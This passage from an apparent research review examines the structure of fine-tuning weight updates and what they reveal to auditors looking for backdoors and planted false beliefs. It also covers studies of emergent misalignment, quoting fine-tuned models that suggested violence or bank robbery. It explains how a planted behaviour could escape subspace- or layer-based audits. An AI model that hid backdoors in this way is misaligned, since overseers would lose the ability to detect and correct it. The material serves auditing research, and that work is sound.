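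Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, tested more directly whether an update's strongest directions carry what the model learned. They studied preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data, a few of the update's singular values grew well above the rest during training, but the smaller ones did not disappear.

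The main experiment used two rank-64 adapters trained on artificial problems with checkable answers. One training run used mostly short, direct problems, and the other put more weight on problems that need several steps. Each ΔW was split into its 16 strongest directions and the remainder, and each part was loaded into the base model separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems like those in training and on "trap" problems, which are designed to expose shortcuts.

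| Part of the update loaded | Direct run, familiar | Direct run, trap | Multi-step run, familiar | Multi-step run, trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.1 | 32.9 | 16.1 | 32.9 |
| All of it | 22.6 | 50.6 | 21.0 | 46.0 |
| 16 strongest directions | 0.7 | 21.2 | 2.6 | 45.4 |
| Weaker directions | 15.7 | 31.9 | 15.9 | 29.9 |

The weaker directions did almost nothing by themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions carry the dominant behavioural effect. Those directions do change the base model's behaviour, but often not in the same way as the full update. Averaged over the six sets of test problems, the scores with only the strongest directions differed from those with the full update by 20.5 percentage points in the direct run and 12.5 in the multi-step run. The base model's scores were closer to those with the full update, differing by 10.2 and 11.1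 points. By this measure, an auditor who kept only the strongest directions would get a less accurate picture of the fine-tuned model's behaviour than one who simply tested the base model.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the strongest directions from one run with the weaker ones from the other. The mixed models behaved much like models with the strongest directions alone, differing by 3.2 and 3.4 points on average. They differed more, by 10.8 and 18.3 points, from models with the full update that had supplied those directions. Another run's weaker directions apparently could not replace the original ones, which suggests that the weaker directions contain something specific to their own run that has an effect only in combination with the strongest.

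In another test, they kept only the 16 strongest directions after every training step. The resulting models scored 16% and 20% on familiar problems, compared with 28% and 33% for unrestricted training and 14% for the base model. The weaker directions were therefore also useful during training.

None of this shows which directions are specific to the preferences. The closest to a matched control was a set of adapters trained on the same prompts, with the answer pairs shuffled among the prompts. Zhang and colleagues reported the accuracy of those adapters but not their singular directions. All of their updates also came from LoRA, which had already limited them to 64 directions.

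### Sparse updates

An update can also be concentrated in the sense that it leaves most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include preference tuning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

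To test whether the changed weights were sufficient, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or better, and 94% of the weights in one and 90.5% in the other matched the originals. All of them matched when differences of up to 0.0001 were ignored, but that tolerance is lenient because reinforcement learning often moves weights by less. The experiment also doesn't show that these weights were necessary. Zhang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Adewuyi and colleagues suggesting that random sparse sets of weights may be enough.

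Later work attributes much of the sparsity to rounding. Developers usually store and run these models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight w changes in this format only if training moves it by roughly |w|/256 or more. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that at each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the stored values did not change.

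At the learning rate used in training, a typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.0005 can change after one step. The training program usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small movements accumulate, so a weight that looks unchanged in the released model may have moved slightly during training.

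Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the size of each weight. They found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Their paper and one by Miahi and Belilovsky both report that sparsity also mostly or entirely disappeared in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with 32-bit numbers.

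The share of weights that an update changes also depends on the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91% of the weights stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, compared with only about 7% after preference tuning on unfamiliar text. Text that the model already predicts well adds little to the update, and rounding hides many of the small changes.

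Sparse updates can have high rank. The ones Mukherjee and colleagues measured had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This figure counts every singular direction with nonzero strength, however weak, so it doesn't conflict with the low effective ranks in *Behemoth*. Rounding can create the extra rank. If training moved a matrix along a single direction and rounding erased the change at irregular positions, the stored difference would span many directions.

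The sparsity is also a poor sign of any particular behaviour, because the base model strongly influences which weights change. Zhu and colleagues found that models trained from one base with different data and algorithms changed many of the same weights. They then rotated or reordered the weights in two layers of another model without changing its function, and trained it again. The overlap with the weights changed in an ordinary run fell to chance level in those two layers but stayed high in the others.

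Zhu and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers the update. However, the rotation also changes which individual weights are small enough for a tiny step to change their rounded values, so rounding could explain at least part of the result. Either way, which weights change depends largely on the base model, and an update can be concentrated and still be generic.

However, two updates can change the same weights in different directions. For example, the updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) alter the same two weights but are perpendicular. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two reinforcement-learning models were almost perpendicular at every layer. The generic part of such updates may therefore be more in which weights change than in how they change.

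Sparsity isn't a reliable guide to side effects either. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that neither sparsity nor the rank of the gradient consistently predicted how much a model forgets. A better predictor was how far the model's output probabilities had moved from the base model's on the new task. Most planted behaviours in the detection literature come from supervised fine-tuning, which changes nearly every weight, so an auditor can seldom narrow the search by looking only at the weights that changed.

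### Where a behaviour is and where it can be changed

The evidence on which layers change is mixed. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly all layers and matrices, except for the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale activations and hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse*, which studied different models, found that most of the changes made by reinforcement learning were in the middle layers. Neither result shows which layers are needed for the new behaviour, because testing that requires an intervention.

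Panigrahi and colleagues introduced grafting, an early method for locating the important weights in a fine-tuning update, in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned a model on a classification task, used optimisation to search for a small set of weights that mattered, and copied the fine-tuned values of only those weights into the base model. Copying about 0.01% of the weights recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

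The grafting result is stronger evidence than a count of changed weights, because it shows that a tiny part of the update is enough for the task. But the search selects weights for their effect on the task score, so other sets might also work. The graft may also include generic or domain changes, such as learning to answer in the required format. Testing for this would require grafting the same positions from a matched control.

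Knowing where a model stores something also doesn't show where somebody could change it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022) popularised causal tracing. The researcher disrupts a model's processing of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at one place. If the right answer returns, the information evidently passes through that place. The paper also introduced ROME, which rewrites a fact by calculating a change to the weights of one MLP layer.

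*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer gave no useful guidance on which layer would be best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers other than those identified by tracing. A likely reason is that tracing follows information through the original model, whereas an edit can override that information anywhere on its way to the output.

Iofinova and Alistarh found something similar in their artificial model, which has six blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Tracing was useful for choosing where to apply ROME, which worked best in the first block. It was less useful for fine-tuning, where changing the last blocks preserved more of the model's other knowledge. Fine-tuning the attention layer or the MLP layer of a single block was enough to change one fact.

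Someone who plants a false belief may therefore have considerable choice about where to put it. An auditor who searches only the layers where the base model handles the true fact could miss the change. Comparing the weights with the base model's would show which layers changed, but that might be every layer if the attacker trained the whole model.

The location and rank of an update can also affect how far a behaviour spreads, even when the training examples are the same. In one version of the *Behemoth* data, two attributes always had matching values. Iofinova and Alistarh trained the model to give the same value of the first attribute for every subject, and checked whether the second changed to match. The second attribute often changed with low-rank updates, changed less as the rank increased, and hardly changed after full fine-tuning. The choice of layers also determined whether it mostly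 changed or stayed almost entirely the same.

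## How much fine-tunes of one model have in common

To find out which part of an update is generic, researchers have to compare fine-tunes with one another as well as with the base model. Updates for different tasks are often nearly perpendicular, yet hundreds of fine-tuned models also seem to fit into a few shared directions. Both can be true, because perpendicular updates can be different combinations of the same directions.

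### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated the whole model's weight difference as one long list of numbers, called the task vector. They added, subtracted and scaled task vectors and applied the results to the base model, which is called task arithmetic.

Many of the experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fine-tuned separately on eight tasks such as recognising cars or handwritten digits. Adding the vectors for two tasks to the base model produced a combined model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy. The best model that combined all eight vectors kept 91.2%.

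Subtracting a task's fine-tuning update from a model made it worse at that task. In the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Subtracting a random vector with the same size in each layer lowered it only to 60.9%, so the direction of the change mattered. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell from 75.5% to 72.9% in both cases, so that side effect may come from the size of the change rather than its direction.

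The same method reduced an unwanted behaviour. GPT-2 Large produced toxic text 4.8% of the time before fine-tuning on toxic comments and 57% of the time after. Subtracting the fine-tuned model's task vector from the base model lowered the base model's rate to 0.8%. Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on non-toxic comments from the same dataset. Comparing the toxic and non-toxic models would have been close to using a matched control, but they used the non-toxic model only as an alternative way to reduce toxicity.

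In another experiment, they did subtract one fine-tune from another. They wanted a model that could tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones without training on labelled Yelp reviews. They trained one model only to predict Yelp text and another only to predict Amazon text, then subtracted the second from the first. This difference estimates the domain part, and they added it to the task vector of a model trained on labelled Amazon reviews. Adding it raised the smallest model's accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after training on labelled Yelp reviews. The largest model gained only 0.1 points.

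The task vectors were usually close to perpendicular. The largest cosines were between related tasks, among three that involve recognising digits and between two that use satellite images. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that task vectors can be added with little interference because they are nearly perpendicular, but this is probably only part of the explanation. When *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced the CLIP models with linear approximations, in which the effects of weight changes add up, the combined models became significantly less accurate. Successful addition therefore depends partly on nonlinear effects, which a cosine between weight vectors does not measure.

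### Perpendicular updates in the same subspace

A cosine near zero is weak evidence that two updates have nothing in common. For random vectors with n entries, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.00024 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. A value that looks like zero on a chart can therefore be many times larger than expected by chance. *VeRA* (2023), which introduces a variant of LoRA built on random matrices, reports a mean cosine of 0.002 between LoRA and VeRA updates, compared with −0.00008 between LoRA updates and random matrices.

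Cosine similarity also doesn't show the structure inside each layer. The thesis *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) splits the task vector into one matrix per layer and decomposes each into its singular directions, called task singular vectors. Crisostomi argues that task vectors resemble gradients and so share their low-rank structure. The thesis uses this structure to compress fine-tuned models and reduce interference when combining them.

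Two updates can also be compared by the subspaces that their strongest singular directions span. The k strongest output directions of each update form the columns of a matrix, U₁ for the first update and U₂ for the second. The subspace each set spans contains every linear combination of its directions. The singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the principal angles, which measure how closely the two subspaces line up. The average of the squared cosines is the subspace overlap, which is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 16/4,096, or 0.4%. The same calculation works for input directions.

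Now consider two updates built from the same directions:

A = 3u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ
B = u₁v₁ᵀ − 3u₂v₂ᵀ

The two updates differ only in their coefficients, which are (3, 1) and (1, −3). They are perpendicular as whole vectors, because 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0. But they read from the same two input directions and write in the same two output directions, so their subspace overlap is 1 on both sides.

The more directions fine-tunes use, the smaller the cosines between their updates tend to be. Suppose that every fine-tune uses the same 16 input and 16 output directions of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, with random coefficients. Each update then has 256 coefficients, so the cosines between updates have a standard deviation of 1/16, or about 0.06. If the fine-tunes share only the output directions, the standard deviation falls to about 0.004. Nearly perpendicular task vectors are therefore to be expected even when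 fine-tunes share a small subspace.

If an auditor removes only the part of B that points along A, B doesn't change, because the two are perpendicular. Removing every direction that A uses deletes B completely. A backdoor that combined familiar directions in an unusual way would survive the first operation but not the second.

### Splitting updates into shared and unique parts

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, use subspaces to divide each update in two. For each layer, their method works as follows:

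1. Decompose each update into singular directions and form the projection P = UUᵀ from its output directions. Multiplying a vector by P keeps whatever lies in the update's output subspace and deletes the rest.
2. Multiply the projections for all the updates together. A direction that lies in every output subspace passes through unchanged, while one missing from any of them shrinks or disappears.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this product, which are the directions it only rescales. Keep those with an eigenvalue, or rescaling factor, above 0.85.
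4. Project each update onto the kept directions to get its shared part. Subtract that from the update to get its unique part.

For two updates, the eigenvalues are the squared cosines of the principal angles, so directions up to about 23 degrees apart pass a threshold of 0.85.

This method would classify everything in A and B above as shared, because it compares only the output directions the updates write to, not the inputs that cause them to write there. If a backdoor responds to a rare trigger but pushes the output in a common direction, the method will assign it to the shared part.

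The projection also gives every singular direction equal weight, however weak it is. If a square update has full rank, as updates from full fine-tuning often do, P leaves every vector unchanged. When all the updates are like this, the method counts everything as shared. An analyst can avoid this by dropping the weak directions first, but the split then depends on the cutoff.

Damirchi and colleagues tested the method on pairs of artificial matrices with 100 known shared directions. Without noise, it recovered all of them. With moderate noise, the recovered directions were on average less than 30 degrees from the true ones. The test shows that the method can find a large shared subspace, but they did not test it on one weak direction present in only one matrix, which would be closer to a planted behaviour.

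The other tests measured whether the two parts were useful for editing models. In one, they adapted CLIP to each of ten image datasets by combining task vectors from other datasets, with coefficients tuned on the target. The average accuracies were:

| Vectors combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.7% |
| Original task vectors | 58.3% |
| Shared parts only | 61.5% |
| Unique parts only | 55.3% |

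The shared parts transferred best, which fits the idea that they contain something general. Some of their advantage may come from having more coefficients to tune, because the method produces a shared part for each pair of tasks. The unique parts still improved on the base model by 8.6 points, so they were evidently not specific to their own tasks.

The most relevant test for planted behaviours concerned toxicity. Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on toxic text and removed from the update the directions it shared with other Llama fine-tunes, including models trained on physics and Roman history. They subtracted the remainder from the base model. This reduced the toxicity score on the ToxiGen benchmark from 79.1 to 32.1, while subtracting the whole update reduced it only to 73.1. The average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 35.9 to 34.2, compared with 31.5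 when the whole update was subtracted. Using more fine-tunes to identify the shared directions reduced the damage to these abilities.

This is good evidence that removing what other fine-tunes share can isolate a behaviour more cleanly. But there was no control trained on non-toxic text from the same sources, so the remainder could still include the style and format of the toxic datasets. Toxicity was also the main content of the training data, whereas a backdoor might appear in only a small fraction of a model's training data.

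### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture converge on a common low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their training data or starting weights. They studied more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 versions of Llama-3-8B.

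For the Mistral adapters, the researchers collected the rank vectors of one LoRA matrix, A or B, from the same layer of every adapter. 500 adapters of rank 16 give 8,000 vectors. They then used principal component analysis, subtracting the average vector and applying the singular value decomposition, to find the directions that account for the most variance. For complete models, they applied a similar procedure to the full weight matrices.

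Kaushik and colleagues report that about 16 directions captured most of the variance in both the Mistral adapters and the ViTs. They then tested whether these directions also described new models by projecting a new model's weights onto the shared subspace, discarding everything outside it, and measuring how well the model still worked.

For nine Mistral tasks left out of the analysis, the original adapters scored 73.7 on Rouge-L, which measures how closely generated text matches a reference answer. A subspace built from 50 other adapters gave 55.8, rising to 66.1 with 150 adapters, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. Projection onto 16 directions reduced accuracy more for ViTs left out of the analysis (from 91.3% to 87.8%) than for those included in it (from 94.4% to 94.1%).

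The subspace could also be used for training. Fixing its directions cut the number of trainable parameters in a ViT from 86 million to about 10,000. The model reached 90.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, compared with 92.8% for full training. The gap was larger on a dataset of flowers, where it reached 90.1% and full training reached 98.8%. So a shared subspace can contain much of what a new task needs but still omit something important.

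### Other explanations for the shared subspace

The results for complete models may largely reflect the base model they all share. Kaushik and colleagues list the ViTs as fine-tunes of a single pretrained model. Their algorithm subtracts an average value for each feature, but not the base model's weight matrix, so the base weights remain in all 500 models. Five hundred identical copies of the base model would also appear to share a subspace. If each update were 1% of the base matrix's size, the updates would contribute about one ten-thousandth of the total squared size.

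Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They show in their theoretical analysis that subtracting each weight's average would remove the base, and they note that their algorithm averages by feature instead. Sixteen directions is also surprisingly few for complete weight matrices, given that Biderman and colleagues' Llama-2-7B matrix needed about 2,000.

LoRA adapters avoid this problem because they do not contain the base weights, but their starting values can create a similar one. In standard LoRA, the matrix A starts out random and B starts at zero. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, trained Llama-2-7B adapters for classification and summarisation. Training barely changed A from its starting values, so the A matrices of two adapters were highly similar when both used the same random seed and had little in common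 when the seeds differed, even for the same task.

Other experiments also point to the starting values. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) started B at random and A at zero, and the pattern of differences between the matrices reversed. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) found that A moved away from its starting values but stayed similar across models trained on different portions of one dataset. A therefore learned something, but this result doesn't show that learning caused the similarity.

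If the 500 Mistral adapters used one seed, their A matrices all started with the same 16 directions. Since A changes little during training, an analysis of A would find about 16 shared directions whatever the tasks were. But a shared seed cannot fully explain the results on new tasks, because the score kept improving as more adapters were added, and a single adapter would be enough to reveal A's starting directions.

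The B matrices are better evidence of a generic part, because they all start at zero. Ban and Ji found that B stayed relatively similar across tasks and seeds. But the division between A and B is partly arbitrary, because many different pairs have the same product. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest analysing the product BA instead.

Their evidence from models trained from scratch would rule out a common base model as the cause of the similarity, but some of those tests were easy to pass. In nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, they looked for shared patterns within individual filters. A 3-by-3 filter has only nine numbers, so nine directions can represent any such filter exactly. Many of ResNet-50's filters are 1-by-1, each a single number that one direction can represent exactly. With enough directions kept to explain 90% of the variance, classifiers left out of the analysis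 were 80.4% accurate, compared with 81.0% originally. This shows that small filters resemble one another, which is much weaker than showing that whole weight matrices share a subspace.

The choice of null hypothesis also makes the result look stronger. Kaushik and colleagues compare their variance curves with what they would expect if every model used independent directions. But fine-tunes of one base model process text through nearly the same activations, so some overlap is expected anyway. A more demanding comparison would use adapters with the same base and seed, trained on shuffled labels. They tested the weaker leftover directions, and models projected onto those performed much worse. This shows that the strongest directions matter, but it doesn't explain why different models share them.

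The experiments provide evidence that fine-tunes of one base model partly overlap. The best evidence is the improvement on new Mistral tasks and the similarity of the B matrices. These results do not show that 16 directions are enough for fine-tuning in general, or that fine-tuning a different base model would produce the same directions.

### What happens to a rare planted behaviour

None of these studies tested whether a backdoor lies inside or outside the shared subspace, and a measure of total variance would probably miss a backdoor outside it. Suppose 500 updates each have a squared size of 10, and one also contains a perpendicular backdoor with a squared size of 1. The backdoor accounts for 1/5,001 of the total, or 0.02%, so an analyst who keeps only enough directions to explain 95% of the variance will almost certainly discard it. The projected model would lose the backdoor, and its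 average accuracy might hardly change.

A backdoor outside the shared directions would be in the discarded part of the update, so that would be the right place to look. But ordinary fine-tunes also have a discarded part, and the ViTs' loss of 3.5 points shows that it can contain useful, legitimate changes. A large discarded part is therefore not by itself a sign of tampering. If a backdoor used the shared directions, an auditor would have to look for unusual coefficients along those directions instead.

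Some experiments on misaligned models suggest that different kinds of harmful training push models in a common direction. If so, a collection with several models trained this way could make that direction look generic. An auditor would need a collection of clean fine-tunes to avoid this.

A direct test would be to train pairs of models, one backdoored and one a matched control, build the shared subspace from separate clean fine-tunes, and measure how much of the difference within each pair lies in that subspace. The test would also have to vary how often the backdoor appears in the training data. Without such pairs, the "unique" part of an update can be anything the other models in the collection did not learn.

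## Narrow harmful training that produces a shared broad change

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. How often it appears depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48.

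Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether narrow training makes a narrow change. The training data contained only insecure code, so if the model then answers questions about money or politics differently, part of the update must affect more than code. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone was not the cause.

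Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers made the models broadly misaligned. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

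The models trained on correct answers are matched controls, so the broad change is behaviour-specific, even if it would look generic if you compared only harmful fine-tunes.

### How reliable the effect is

Some models are much more susceptible than others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on questions outside the training domain. Their average scores ranged from 0.565 for the 14-billion-parameter Ministral to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour. Qwen's low score may be partly due to the training method, because the adapters changed the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers.

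The change also takes different forms in different fine-tunes. When two fine-tunes had the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, their scores typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart. Random variation in the test questions would explain a gap of only about 0.07. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero across the models on the eight questions, but still increased discriminatory answers.

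*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the phenomenon is brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples appeared to cure misaligned models and protect them against further harmful training. Much of this protection came from a difference in answer length and disappeared when the lengths were matched. Nadaf points out that the length difference was in the good answers generated for those experiments, not in the harmful datasets from earlier work. The result therefore casts doubt on some claims about curing misalignment, but it is not strong evidence against the original effect.

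### Evidence that different datasets cause the same change

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and researchers infer its meaning from the texts that activate it most.

They compared the features' average activations on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 that had increased most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment. One of the most effective features was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the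 fine-tuned models.

The increase in this one feature separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. This is a weaker test of detection than it seems, because they selected the feature using several of the same models, along with questions already known to reveal the misalignment. However, the feature's increase was still among the 100 largest when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data.

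Harmful training also weakens features that the original model uses. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that decreased most is normally active at the start of the assistant's answers. Restoring it brought the misalignment score of every misaligned model below 1%.

Other researchers have found similar convergence by different methods. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Nadaf, found that independently trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. Arturi and colleagues found that different harmful tasks change overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights.

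The activation difference on the training subject also resembles the difference on other subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code. They found the 128 main directions of the activation difference on the training prompts, then reconstructed the difference on unrelated prompts using only those directions and the average difference. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and true differences was about 0.7 to 0.9.

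Unrelated prompts moved more like the training prompts if the two had similar activations before fine-tuning. In the middle layer, this similarity explained about 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked, compared with 3% when random directions replaced those of the training prompts. But the experiment did not include harmless fine-tunes for comparison. Training on good financial advice might also move all prompts in a common direction, so these figures do not show how much of the shared movement is harmful.

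One possible explanation for the convergence is that features have overlapping directions, as Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. If training adds a vector of length 1 along one feature, another feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the first also increases by 0.3. Training that strengthens a feature for bad advice would therefore also strengthen harmful features with similar directions.

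*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests instead that safe behaviour in many domains depends on a few shared directions, and that narrow harmful training suppresses them. These explanations are compatible, and OpenAI's experiments found both kinds of change.

### A subspace that exists before the harmful training

Nadaf tested whether the shared structure is already present before harmful fine-tuning. The test ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing a careful speaker. Any difference in the activations on the response's words therefore comes from the description of the speaker. The four strongest directions of these differences form a "persona subspace" for each domain.

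The subspaces for four domains had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. But subspaces that Nadaf built in the same way from differences in writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so a large overlap between domains doesn't show that a subspace is related to harm. The shared persona directions, however, overlapped the shared style directions by only 0.182, so they are mostly distinct from style.

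Nadaf then examined three published models that other researchers had trained, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports advice. Their activation differences shared a direction, scoring 0.90 on Nadaf's similarity index, while random adapters matched to the real ones scored 0.11. This comparison rules out an artefact of the calculation, but it doesn't include models fine-tuned on harmless data. Models trained on good medical, financial and sports advice might also share a direction, so it is unclear how much of the 0.90 is specific to harm.

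To test whether the persona subspace causes misalignment, Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, and separately added it to the original model. A judge model rated the answers:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal; 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
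| Add the subspace to the original model | up to 45.4% | no misalignment with a random vector added |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

Adding more of the subspace produced more misalignment, up to a maximum of 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers were coherent up to that point. This is good evidence that the subspace can cause misalignment in this model without any harmful fine-tuning.

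The removal experiment is harder to interpret because it also eliminated the narrow behaviour: the score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to zero. That score came from the same alignment ratings, so anything that improved the answers would lower it. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a reckless speaker at all, rather than a separate component responsible for broad misalignment. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but may have contained less of the model's normal activity.

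When Nadaf removed the persona subspace only after training, while the model generated answers, misalignment fell by about 36%. The subspace may therefore matter more for learning the behaviour than for expressing it, although the later intervention may have been weaker.

### Why the weights look different

Removing the persona subspace from the weight gradients prevents the trained matrices from learning to write in those directions. This removal barely affected misalignment, and the model still learned most of the narrow behaviour, probably because the base model's weights already write into the subspace. Fine-tuning can change the inputs to those weights without changing the weights themselves. The two removal experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so they are an imperfect comparison between activations and weights.

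Nadaf also looked for the persona subspace in the weight differences of the published models. The subspace accounted for only 0.3% of the size of those differences, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment. So an auditor who finds an important direction in the activation difference can't assume it will be prominent in ΔW.

The harmful updates do share a separate set of directions in weight space, which Nadaf derived from the three published models' updates. Preventing a new fine-tune from changing the weights in these directions lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.541 units of log-probability, compared with 0.149 for random directions. This constraint also greatly reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. Nobody has measured how closely these weight directions correspond to the persona subspace.

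### How much of the early change concerns harm

Fine-tuning can make misaligned answers more likely even when the training data are harmless. Nadaf measured this with a margin, the average log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of matched aligned answers. The margin changes smoothly with the weights, so its gradient shows which weight changes would increase it.

At the first step of training, the Adam optimizer moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Nadaf multiplied each weight's step by the margin's gradient for that weight and added up the products. The total predicts how much a very small step in that direction would change the margin.

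The first step on insecure code increased the predicted margin more than the first step on the same code presented as educational material. But the difference was only about 7% of the baseline that the two datasets shared, and insecure code had the larger effect on just 69% of the groups of test prompts. For different kinds of text, the cosine between the first step and the margin's gradient was:

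| First step | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary, harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code, with requests and answers mismatched | 0.0316 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

All the real text pushed the model towards misaligned answers far more than a random change would, and ordinary chat did so more than insecure code. Most of this early push is therefore generic, though Nadaf does not identify its cause. The early push also poorly predicts the finished model, because the full updates of the three published models aligned with the margin's gradient five to seven times less than the first step on insecure code did.

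The small effect of intent did not show up in the models' behaviour. Judges rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers from the insecure-code models as misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational-code models. Betley and colleagues found the reverse, so Nadaf's experiments do not reproduce the control that originally showed that intent matters.

The behaviour-specific part of an update can affect behaviour even when it is small. In a later comparison, Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four domains and another on the same amount of harmless data, also from four domains. The bad data increased the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units and the harmless data by 115.2, so about 90% of the increase would have occurred without any harmful content. Yet judges rated 26.9% of the first model's answers as misaligned and only 1.0% of the second's. Both models also became more likely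 to produce the aligned answers, which is one reason a large increase for the misaligned ones need not change behaviour.

All these experiments used LoRA on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf extracted the persona subspace from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, so it is unclear whether pretraining or assistant training created that subspace.

### Keeping harmful behaviour in one domain

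Researchers can show that the narrow and broad changes are separable if they have a model that learns to give bad advice in one domain but behaves normally elsewhere. Ordinary training does not seem to produce such a model easily. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried many learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice. On their larger sets of test questions, no run that learned the training data equally well scored more than about four points better out of 100 on broad alignment. They also cite later work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that training reaches general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment.

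The pruning experiments of Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, come closer to producing narrow harm. They set selected weights in the original model to zero before the harmful fine-tuning. To select the weights, they:

1. Fine-tuned a model on one kind of bad advice and collected its answers in that domain.
2. Estimated how much setting each weight w to zero would increase the loss L on those answers. The first-order estimate is −w × ∂L/∂w.
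3. Chose the weights with the largest estimated increases, excluding any that were also important for ordinary tasks.

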